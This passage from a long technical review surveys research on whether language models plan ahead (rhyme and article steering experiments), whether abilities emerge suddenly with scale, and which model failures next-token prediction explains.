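They added this vector to the activations at one token of a new first line that ended in "-ick", then let the model write the second line. If the second line rhymed with "-ain", the altered activations had influenced a word several tokens later. In nearly all the models, adding the vector produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally produced a correct one. The exceptions were some of the models that were worst at rhyming.

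To test for backward planning, the researchers took a finished second line, removed its last word, deleted the first line, and asked the model to supply the missing word. Without the first line, only the remaining words of the second could favor a rhyme. Every model supplied a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance. Lines written under steering towards a different rhyme favored the new family in the same way. For example, a first line ending in "wing" originally led to "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steering towards "-ight" changed it to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", where "golden" makes "light" likely even without the first line.

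The team repeated the experiment with questions whose answers need different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart". Steering at the question mark changed the answer, and it also changed the balance of "a" and "an" in all 23 models. They concluded that implicit planning is a "universal mechanism", present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. They found it was stronger in larger models.

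### Less planning in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen reached a more cautious conclusion from one family of models, Qwen-3. They gave models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right article depends on a noun the model hasn't written yet. Models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". The smallest model that chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it had 14 billion parameters.

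A model can in principle get these articles right without representing any noun, so the researchers examined the models' internal activity. At the word "is", they found features for the coming noun, such as "accountant". Setting these features to zero made the 14-billion-parameter model worse at predicting "an". When a model had failed, multiplying the features by five greatly improved its predictions of "an". Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a", presumably because "a" is the default.

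The feature for "accountant" might raise the probability of "an" just because the two words go together. To test this, the researchers changed the noun features but froze all the others, so that the noun features could only affect the output directly. The effect was much weaker, so the noun features work partly through other features that select an article. The larger models also handled "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where choosing "is" depends on working out that one dog remains. Smaller models could often do the subtraction but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

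When writing couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. The researchers then suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and added those from another couplet. The model used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which counts as forward planning by their definition. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from lines written with and without this steering, then had the steered model finish both. It produced the new rhyme equally often in each case, so steering had apparently not made the rest of the line better suited to the new rhyme.

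Qwen-3 sometimes planned a few words ahead. Some features promoted a particular word, such as "night", before a phrase like "in the night". When the researchers added such features to ordinary stories, the larger models more often wrote a whole phrase that led up to the word. But few couplets contained these features.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is about how much influence on earlier words counts as planning. Maar and colleagues count any clear influence on the words before the rhyme or answer, so a model qualifies if steering it towards "eye" makes it write "an" slightly more often. Hanna and Ameisen first check whether the model gets the article right. They also found features that promoted the correct article in models that usually got it wrong, and they describe planning at 4 and 8 billion parameters as "nascent". The two papers' results on articles are closer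 than the terms "universal" and "emerges with scale" suggest.

The couplet results differ more, probably partly because the tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it supplied the missing word. A model steered strongly toward rhymes with "-ain" may produce one after almost any line, which would hide a modest contribution from the earlier words. Maar and colleagues removed the steering along with the first line, so their test should detect weaker effects. It could also detect some effects other than planning. Lines ending in "night" are often about darkness, and a second line on the same subject may make "light" likely even if the model didn't plan for it.

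Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, set a stricter standard. They count a model as planning only if it has a feature that represents a specific future word, and suppressing that feature changes the next token, changes at least one word in between, and removes the future word from the text. They gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter Google model, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met their standard. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where sounds from "grab it" combined with the idea of compulsion in "had to". Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find this kind of improvisation in Claude.

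Even so, a model that prepared for the sound of a rhyme without choosing a specific word would fail this test but could pass Maar and colleagues' test. A search through features can also miss a plan that those features don't capture, and steering with a large vector can make a model behave in ways it normally wouldn't.

### Where is the plan?

Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. This is the strongest reason to doubt that planning is universal, because the last word is also the cue for the rhyme. If a researcher changes the activations at "brick" to resemble those at "rain", the model may simply behave as if the first line had ended in "rain". A newline has no sound of its own, so a rhyme that the model stores there and uses later is better evidence of a plan.

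Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two places directly. In the largest model of each family they tested, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the newline. They then replaced the activations at one token with those from a couplet with a different rhyme, and counted how often the second line switched to that rhyme. The table shows the results for four models when they replaced the activations in all layers at once.

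| Model | New rhyme after a change at the last word | New rhyme after a change at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the newline. The other models also had this information there, but kept attending to the rhyme word itself as they wrote. Similarly, the chess networks seemed to contain a representation of the board that played no part in their moves. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B. Gemma switches from using the rhyme word to using the newline around layer 30 of 62, where a few attention heads copy the rhyme information from one to the other. Replacing the outputs of five heads produced the new rhyme in 57% of lines, compared with 63% for replacing everything at the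 best single layer. These percentages come from only five pairs of prompts, but a steering experiment with many more prompts gave the same pattern.

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports a similar result for small open models. In one example, adding a planned word at the last token before the model started writing raised that word's probability from about one in 100 million to 45.7%. The same change at the newline had no effect.

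None of this rules out backward planning in the other models. A model could attend to "brick" halfway through the second line and start choosing words that lead to "trick". Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in Gemma2 9B that do roughly this. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they substantially affect the next word only at certain points, usually near the end of the second line. In four examples, changing these two heads alone reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering. Using the first line's ending partway through the second is still preparation for a later word, but it is less impressive than choosing "rabbit" before the line begins.

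### Is look-ahead a by-product?

Rhymes are a special case, because the form constrains a later word. In ordinary prose, researchers can also read future tokens from a model's activations, but not very far ahead. On general text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than guesses based on word frequency.

This kind of look-ahead may not need planning. Suppose a feature indicates that a text is a recipe. It helps the model predict the next word, and since the text will still be a recipe ten words later, a probe can also use it to guess later words. Rofin and colleagues tested this explanation, called the breadcrumbs account, on Gemma 2 2B. They removed features one at a time and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. They also trained a linear probe on the model's activations to guess tokens up to five places further ahead.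 The probe relied less on features that mainly affect later tokens than on features that mainly affect the next one, the reverse of what we would expect if look-ahead came from pre-caching.

They call this strong evidence that look-ahead comes from features that are useful at several positions and not from implicit planning. Such features do seem to explain look-ahead in ordinary text, but that doesn't rule out planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense. In their main example, the feature for "accountant" helps to predict "an", which is the next token, so direct learning can produce the feature without pre-caching. The same is true of a planned "rabbit" whenever it changes the word that Claude is about to write. The experiment also averaged over general text, so a few cases of real planning would barely change the result.

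Yan and colleagues offer another reason why look-ahead seems so short. They suggest that a model's early plans keep changing because a prompt written by a person differs subtly from the model's own style, which leaves the model uncertain how to continue. As the model's own text accumulates, its plans should settle. They had two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters list 60 guesses at people's heights, and fitted regressions to predict each guess from the activations eight tokens earlier. The share of the variation that the regressions explained rose during the list to nearly 0.8 for one model and almost 1 for the other. But the models always chose the most likely token, which often makes their output repetitive. If the lists settled into a pattern such as 0, 2, 4, 6, later numbers would become easier to predict without any planning. The researchers also didn't change the activations to see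 whether the guesses changed.

### Planning in code, and what training encourages

Programmers often need to know what comes later in their code. Nainani and colleagues applied their strict test to 60 short programming tasks that the chat version of Gemma-2-2B could solve. They could classify 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. In one task, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for that "1" was already active when the model was about to write a comma in the sorting command. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of adding the instruction to use the second element, and the program failed.

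This is more planning than the same model showed on the couplet. That fits Rofin and colleagues' finding that, in Gemma 2 2B, features connected with code and other formal text were unusually common among those that mainly affected later tokens, though they were also unusually common among those that mainly affected the next token. Hanna and Ameisen likewise conclude that models don't have a general ability to plan. Models seem to learn separate mechanisms for particular tasks, starting with those that reduce the loss most often, and English text contains far more choices between "a" and "an" than rhyming couplets.

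Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that pretraining does little to encourage models to plan backward. Under teacher forcing, the model always predicts from the correct preceding text, so even if it fails to predict "an", it still predicts "accountant" with "an" in place. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* also attributes failures at finding paths to teacher forcing. Training a model on its own output, as in reinforcement learning, may encourage it to prepare more, because it must continue from any word it chooses badly. Hanna and Ameisen didn't test this hypothesis.

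In the models tested, later training seems to have improved a planning ability that next-token prediction had already produced, though the evidence is limited. The base version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 tasks on which the chat version improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the chat version planned. In several of its failures, the base model planned for the wrong output. On one formula, it prepared for both the correct "2" and a mistaken minus sign, and it answered correctly once the researchers suppressed the minus sign. Maar and colleagues also found that instruction-tuned models generally rhymed better and scored higher on planning than their base versions.

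## Do new abilities appear suddenly as prediction improves?

Among the Qwen-3 models, the choice between "a" and "an" became reliable only at 14 billion parameters. The training loss shows no such step. It falls so regularly as models grow that developers can predict it with a formula, called a scaling law. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, quote the one for DeepMind's Chinchilla models:

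$$L(N,D)=1.61+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.86. Making both ten times larger lowers it to 1.73.

That 7% drop doesn't show what the larger model will be able to do. The loss is an average over every token in the test text, so two models can have the same loss even if one is better at arithmetic and the other at French. A model can also gain an ability that matters for only a few tokens while its average loss hardly changes.

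### The 2022 claim and the scoring reply

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. It concludes that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. One of its examples is a set of arithmetic problems, including three-digit addition. The smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters, or about $2\times10^{22}$ training operations. Scores for Google's LaMDA models rose sharply at 68 billion parameters. OpenAI later claimed that its video generator Sora also had emergent abilities.

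In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$.

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token in bits | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
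|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.32 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 removes, on average, three of the five wrong tokens in a ten-token answer, but the model still gets nearly nine answers in ten wrong. Raising it again to 0.95 removes only one and a half more wrong tokens, yet the share of fully correct answers rises from 11% to 60%. This calculation treats errors as independent, although in practice one wrong carry can spoil several digits. Schaeffer and colleagues still found that the approximation reproduced the general shape of the published jumps.

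They tested the explanation on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens needed correcting, performance improved smoothly with size. Small tests had also made weak models look completely incapable. A model that solves one problem in a thousand will usually score zero on a test of 100 problems. With more problems, every model scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 benchmarks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, neither of which gives partial credit.

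Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six of their emergent tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved even in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they considered the scoring explanation incomplete because abilities also emerged on many classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice rather than a long string.

All-or-nothing scoring can also be the right choice. A phone number with one wrong digit is useless, so a model whose per-token accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.95 becomes much more useful, even if nothing changed abruptly inside it.

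Smooth scores don't guarantee good forecasts either. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, showed that multiple-choice results also depend on the wrong options. Suppose the probability of the right option rises from 0.10 to 0.20 while that of a wrong one rises from 0.05 to 0.25. The model has become better at predicting the right answer, but it now chooses the wrong one. For about 90% of the questions in one science set, the probability of the right answer closely followed the amount of training computation. That fell to 40% when the researchers rescaled the probabilities to cover only the listed options.

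### Thresholds that survive smooth scoring

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss performed about equally well on 12 benchmarks, whatever their size. On eight of the benchmarks, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and school maths problems in each language, models scored no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then started to improve.

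The threshold remained when the researchers scored the exam questions by the probability each model gave the right answer, and when they used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, so lower is better. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but no model that had not yet reached the threshold beat 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four options 25% on every question. The early improvement may only mean that the models were becoming less confident in wrong answers.

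This is good evidence that scoring doesn't explain every jump, though Du and colleagues didn't try smooth scores on the maths problems. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their corpus and their way of splitting text into tokens.

At such a threshold, the models may be learning something less impressive than the subject of the test. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, attribute the jump on MMLU, the English-language exam benchmark, to models learning the multiple-choice format. Learning the format probably doesn't fully explain the jump, because Du and colleagues' models improved steadily on a reading test with a similar format.

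Zhao and colleagues argue that whether a model gains an ability depends partly on luck. They trained small transformers on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups: those that could add numbers longer than any in training, and those that mostly couldn't. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. If that share goes from 40% to 60%, the typical run goes from failure to success, and a researcher who trains only one model of each size may see a sudden jump.

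They found the same split in a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. They retrained 80 copies, each with part of the final layers randomised, on news articles with 10% exam questions mixed in. Some copies scored near zero because they never learned to give a valid answer, while others scored at least 25%, the rate expected from guessing. The two groups remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't cause the split.

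### Rare skills and the smooth average

Loss can fall smoothly even if a model learns every skill abruptly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) imagine that prediction depends on a long list of separate skills, each of which a model either has or lacks. They assume that the $k$-th most common skill helps with a share of tokens proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, and that models learn the common skills first. A model with the first $n$ skills then has a loss of

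$$L_n\approx L_\infty+c\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss with every skill and $c$ is a constant. This is a smooth curve with the same general shape as a scaling law. With $\alpha=0.4$, the hundredth skill is useful about 630 times less often than the first, so learning it barely changes the average, just as naming the culprit barely improves the score on a detective novel.

The researchers built a dataset of 500 tasks that fits these assumptions. In each task, the network had to say whether three particular bits out of 100 added up to an odd number. Some tasks came up far more often than others. The network went abruptly from guessing to solving each task, but at different times for different tasks, and the average loss fell smoothly.

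When Michaud and colleagues followed individual tokens of real text across language models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens dropped at a single model size, but on most it improved at several. They suggest this is because most tokens depend on several skills. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since enough small jumps can add up to almost any gradual curve. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also reports that the theory usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps.

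A skill that appears abruptly may still have a detectable precursor. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seed, and tried to predict when each would learn induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence. Induction builds on an attention head that looks at the previous token. The runs formed this head in almost exactly the same order as they learned induction, which allowed predictions typically 975 steps ahead, about 15% of the training. A rule based on the training loss predicted the order equally well, but only 50 steps ahead.

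The simple version of this forecast failed in an artificial language where looking at the previous token was useful in its own right. The previous-token head formed in all ten runs where the model could not learn induction, so the forecast wrongly predicted induction each time. A rule that included more of the mechanism avoided these false alarms, but researchers can only forecast an ability this way if they already understand how it works.

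### From lower loss to combinations of skills

Arora and Goyal try to derive a model's abilities from its loss. They point out that the 1.61 in the Chinchilla formula is the entropy of the text, which no model can remove. The rest is excess loss, which is avoidable. Making the model and its data ten times larger cuts this excess by about half, from about 0.25 to 0.12, although total loss falls by only 7%.

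They connect excess loss to understanding with an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A person asked who feared violence is certain it was the councilmen, so a model that gives each group a probability of one half has 1 bit of excess loss on the answer. Ambiguous pronouns are common, so a model that can't resolve them should also have higher loss on the surrounding text.

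The theory makes three main assumptions:

- A model's loss on questions like this one closely tracks its excess loss on ordinary text.
- Each passage requires $k$ skills, drawn at random from a large set. Winograd's sentence needs pronoun resolution, an understanding of "because" and some knowledge of demonstrations.
- The scaling law continues to hold.

Few errors overall don't guarantee competence at most skills, because the errors might all involve the same ones. Arora and Goyal use random graph theory to limit how far this can go. If a model makes mistakes on a fraction $\theta$ of passages, then at least $1-\alpha$ of the skills have an error rate of at most $\beta\theta$, provided that

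$$H(\theta)+k\theta\left(H(\alpha\beta)-\alpha\beta\log\frac{1}{\alpha}-(1-\alpha\beta)\log\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right)<0$$

where $H(x)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $x$. For example, if each passage needs eight skills and the model fails on 10% of passages, at least 80% of the skills have an error rate below about 31%. The bound holds however unluckily the errors fall.

To extend this to pairs of skills, they join passages two at a time. A joined passage is about twice as likely to contain an error, so a larger model with half the excess loss does as well on joined passages as the smaller one did on single passages. They conclude that a model ten times larger is as competent at pairs of skills as the smaller one was at single skills, and that another factor of ten extends this competence to groups of four. With 10,000 skills, there are about $4\times10^{14}$ groups of four,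 many more than the 15.1 trillion tokens in K2-Horizon's main pretraining. A model that was competent at even a tenth of these groups must therefore have learned to combine skills in ways that were not in its training data.

That would be a strong reply to the view that models only repeat what is in their training text, but it depends heavily on the assumptions. The argument relies mainly on the link between questions and excess loss, and Arora and Goyal prove only that some rather artificial questions have a similar property. Skills in real text don't mix at random; legal vocabulary, for example, mostly appears alongside legal reasoning. Joining two passages also adds no question that requires both, so some of the "competence at pairs" may just be competence at two separate passages. The theory can't predict how quickly a model will improve in a particular subject, such as mathematics, because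 it starts from the average loss.

### How well can researchers forecast abilities?

Loss does not reliably predict performance on individual tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed a simple curve for only 18 of them (39%) as loss fell. For the others, performance was noisy, jumped, showed no trend, or got worse. Measuring loss on computer code instead of web pages could also reverse which of two training corpora looked better.

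Loss is a better guide to a model's abilities when the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if nobody could have predicted those abilities. But *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found exceptions among models that differed only in one training setting. Some with a lower loss did worse on later tasks.

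Other researchers bypass the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predict accuracy $Q$ directly from training computation $C$:

$$-\log Q=\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

They fit $A$ and $\alpha$ separately for each benchmark. For models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation as those used for the fit, the predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average across 12 benchmarks, and by 5.6 points on school maths problems. But they fitted the curve only to models that scored at least five points above chance, so the method can predict how an ability will grow but not when it will first appear.

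Average loss also discards useful information. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a network to forecast accuracy on 66 tasks from the first 20% of a training run, using the earlier accuracies and the model's probabilities on 256,000 individual tokens. Its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for curves based on average loss, even though those curves used the true future loss. On eight of the ten benchmarks reported separately, a version of the network that used only past accuracies beat one that also used the average probability.

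Average loss was an especially poor predictor of performance in a comparison of 18 reasoning models from different families. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) found that loss on ordinary web text had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with performance on six hard benchmarks. That isn't surprising, since these models had also been through different kinds of later training, including reinforcement learning, which can add abilities that web text doesn't test. The researchers also had each model predict the tokens of expert solutions and combined several measures of how well it did, giving some tokens more weight than others. The combined measures had a correlation of 0.81 with performance.

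Those better forecasts still came entirely from next-token probabilities. Sudden abilities therefore suggest that average loss doesn't fully describe a model, but they don't show that the model is doing something other than next-token prediction. People can also wrongly blame a model's failures on next-token training, as an example from Wei and colleagues shows. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that training it only to predict the next token might be one reason. Google's PaLM, a larger model with the same training objective, later beat chance.

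## Which failures does next-token training explain?

Critics blame next-token prediction for many failures besides the one that PaLM overcame. In *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025) trace a long list of weaknesses to it, including poor planning, incoherent long documents, heavy computation and miscounting the r's in "strawberry". Some of these have other causes. Much of the computation comes from attention, and "strawberry" is hard partly because the model receives tokens instead of letters. A model that predicted a whole paragraph at once from the same tokens would have the same trouble counting letters. If next-token prediction explains models' failures, researchers should be able to use it to predict which tasks models will fail at and which similar tasks they won't.

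### Errors predicted from the objective

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used the way GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were trained to predict which tasks they would do better on. The method comes from cognitive science, where researchers try to understand an intelligent system through the problems it developed to solve. For example, Clark's nutcrackers, birds that store thousands of seeds in the ground, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend less on stored seeds. Language models spend most of their training predicting internet text, so they should do better on tasks that are common in that text than on rare tasks that are equally simple. They should also do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has only one right answer and likelihood shouldn't matter.

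The main example is a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. People on internet forums use a shift of 13, called rot-13, to hide spoilers. In rot-13, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". Decoding is mechanical, but a model that has learned the rule imperfectly has to weigh the letters against what it expects the sentence to say. By Bayes' rule,

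$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

Suppose the letters "bjy" favour "owl" over "own" by 20 to 1, but "own" is 1,000 times as likely to follow "Are they now building a bridge of their". Then "own" is 50 times as likely overall. These numbers are invented, but GPT-4 did write "own" here when the right answer was "owl". A model that had learned the cipher perfectly would give "own" no chance of producing "bjy", so it wouldn't matter how well "own" fit the sentence.

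The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on five tasks.

| Task | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a sentence in rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Put reversed words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

In the first four rows, the unlikely answers are jumbles of words such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" In the last row, they are rare words.

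When GPT-4 counted the words in a list, its accuracy also correlated more strongly with how common the right number is on the internet (rank correlation 0.84) than with how large that number is (0.70). In one example, it correctly counted 30 letters but also answered "30" when there were 29.

Sorting is a particularly good test because the hypothesis also predicts where there should be no gap in accuracy. Web pages mention alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly in alphabetical order and 32% in reverse. Web pages mention ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted 82% of number lists correctly in ascending order and 80% in descending order.

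These predictions were successful, but little of the reasoning behind them depends on predicting the *next* token. A model that learned by filling in hidden words would also come to expect "own" after "their", and would see rot-13 more often than other ciphers. The results are evidence that training on the statistics of text biases models toward common text, whichever token they have to predict. People have a mild version of the same bias, which is why proofreading is hard. McCoy and colleagues also claim only that unlikely cases are *harder* for models, not that models can't handle them. In most tests, they asked for the answer without asking for any working.

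### Does written reasoning remove the bias?

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning before it answers. On the shift cipher, o1 was right 92% of the time for the most likely answers and 47% for the least likely. Both figures are far better than GPT-4's, but the gap between them is at least as wide as GPT-4's.

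The gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared. o1 scored 100% on joining the first letters of words and 99.9% on joining the second letters, a much rarer request. But some tests were now too easy to show a difference. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 again did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also used far more reasoning tokens to join second letters than first letters, despite the nearly equal scores.

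The bias could enter while o1 writes its reasoning, or when it chooses between lines of reasoning that lead to more and less plausible answers. McCoy and colleagues suggest letting models run computer code, which applies a cipher the same way regardless of the message. They tested a version of o1 from September 2024, so its error rates are a poor guide to current models. A current model might decode every message correctly and still need more work for the strange ones, so researchers should measure effort as well as accuracy.

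### Do small errors add up?

According to a more sweeping argument, models that write one token at a time must fail at long outputs. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes this argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, among others. The argument applies the calculation behind all-or-nothing scoring to longer texts. If a model gets each token right 99% of the time, the chance that a text of $n$ tokens has no errors is $0.99^n$, which is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000.

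The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that every token carries the same independent risk and that no error can be repaired. *Beyond Exponential Decay* disputes the equal risk. It argues that a few key tokens decide where a text goes, while grammar and context nearly determine the rest. If $k$ of the $n$ tokens are key, with an error rate of $e_{\text{key}}$ against $e_{\text{non}}$ for the rest, the formula becomes

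$$P(\text{no error})=(1-e_{\text{key}})^k(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Suppose a text of 100 tokens has ten key tokens, each with a 10% risk of error, and the others are practically certain. The average error rate is 1% and the chance of no error is 35%, slightly worse than in LeCun's version. If the text grows to 1,000 tokens without any new key tokens, the chance stays at 35%, whereas in LeCun's version it keeps falling. This reply therefore works only if key tokens become rarer as a text gets longer, which is plausible for an essay but much less so for a long calculation in which every line can go wrong.

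The assumption that errors are permanent is weaker still. In most writing, many continuations are acceptable, and models routinely correct themselves mid-answer. If a model caught and fixed nine in ten errors, the chance of a sound 100-token text would rise from 37% to about 90%. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* adds that a separate program could check the steps and backtrack after a bad one.

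Errors can also make later errors more likely. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes this as exposure bias: teacher forcing gives a model little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches the effect with a simple formula for the risk at step $t$:

$$q_t\approx\bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1}$$

Here $\bar q$ is the risk of an error when everything so far is correct, and $c$ is how strongly earlier errors affect that risk. With $\bar q=0.01$ and $c=0.02$, the risk would reach 7% by step 100. The formula is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to a real model. Exposure bias makes flawed texts worse, but it doesn't change LeCun's 37% chance of a flawless text, because a mistake can only affect what comes after it.

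*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how often models completed long, repetitive tasks without an error. Accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a certain length, from 7 to 344 depending on the test, and then collapsed faster than LeCun's formula predicts. Because one error fails the whole task, the risk per step must have been higher in longer tasks even before the first error. LeCun's formula, which assumes a constant error rate, therefore underestimates accuracy on short tasks and overestimates it on long ones.

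Compounding errors aren't specific to next-token *training*. They also affect people doing long sums by hand, and they would affect a model that had learned to write one token at a time in some other way.

### A first step that training never teaches

Compounding errors spoil the output of a model that has learned to predict well. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* describes a task on which next-token training never produces good predictions in the first place. The model receives a map with several routes leading out from one point, and has to find the route to a given goal. A small example has two routes:

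- 7 → 3 → 9 → 5
- 7 → 1 → 8 → 4

The prompt lists the links in random order (8→4, 7→3, 9→5, 1→8, 7→1, 3→9) and asks for the route from 7 to 4, which is 7, 1, 8, 4. The route is easiest to find by working backward, because only 8 leads to 4, only 1 leads to 8, and only 7 leads to 1.

Teacher forcing gives the model an easier way to predict most of the answer. When it has to predict "8", it has already seen "7, 1", so it only needs to find the link that starts at 1. Likewise, it can predict "4" from the link that starts at 8. The researchers call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a show horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its trainer. The shortcut fails only at the first step, where 7 leads to both 3 and 1.

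Once the model has learned the shortcut, it no longer learns anything from the rest of the route about where to begin. It has to learn the whole backward search from one token, and a search that is right at all but one step still gives the wrong answer. With ten possible operations at each of four steps, the model would have to find one combination in 10,000 without any sign that it was getting closer.

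The researchers trained several networks on 200,000 maps of one shape, with random numbers as labels, and tested them on new maps of the same shape. The table shows how often GPT-2 Large, which had been pretrained on text, gave the whole route correctly.

| Routes | Points per route | Normal training | Route written backward | Whole route predicted at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
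| 2 | 20 | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 5 | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0% |

With normal training, the model did about as well as picking a route at random. When the researchers placed it on a random route, it followed that route to the end, whether or not it led to the goal, more than 99% of the time on every shape except the one with 20 routes. A small transformer given the right first step rarely went wrong, even on routes of 40 points, so compounding errors don't explain the failure. Mamba, a network that doesn't use attention, failed in the same way, so the transformer design isn't the cause.

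When the model wrote the route backward, it no longer faced the hard choice and solved nearly every map. This is also a good reason to expect written reasoning to help, because a model that can write the backward route "4, 8, 1, 7" as working only has to copy it out in reverse. But reversing the order doesn't help in general, because models predict ordinary language less well when it runs backward.

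To make the model predict the whole route at once, the researchers replaced the earlier answer tokens with meaningless ones, which made the shortcut impossible. The model then learned the end of the route first and worked back to the beginning. On two of the five shapes, this training was too hard and the model learned nothing useful. A newer method from *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) also trains the model to look ahead, and it let GPT-2 Large solve the task on various maps.

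Developers of large models use a milder form of this remedy, multi-token prediction. As Wyatt and colleagues describe it, a shared network computes one vector $h_t$ from the text so far, and several output layers each predict a different future token from it:

$$P(x_{t+1},\dots,x_{t+k}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)=\prod_{i=1}^{k}P(x_{t+i}\mid h_t)$$

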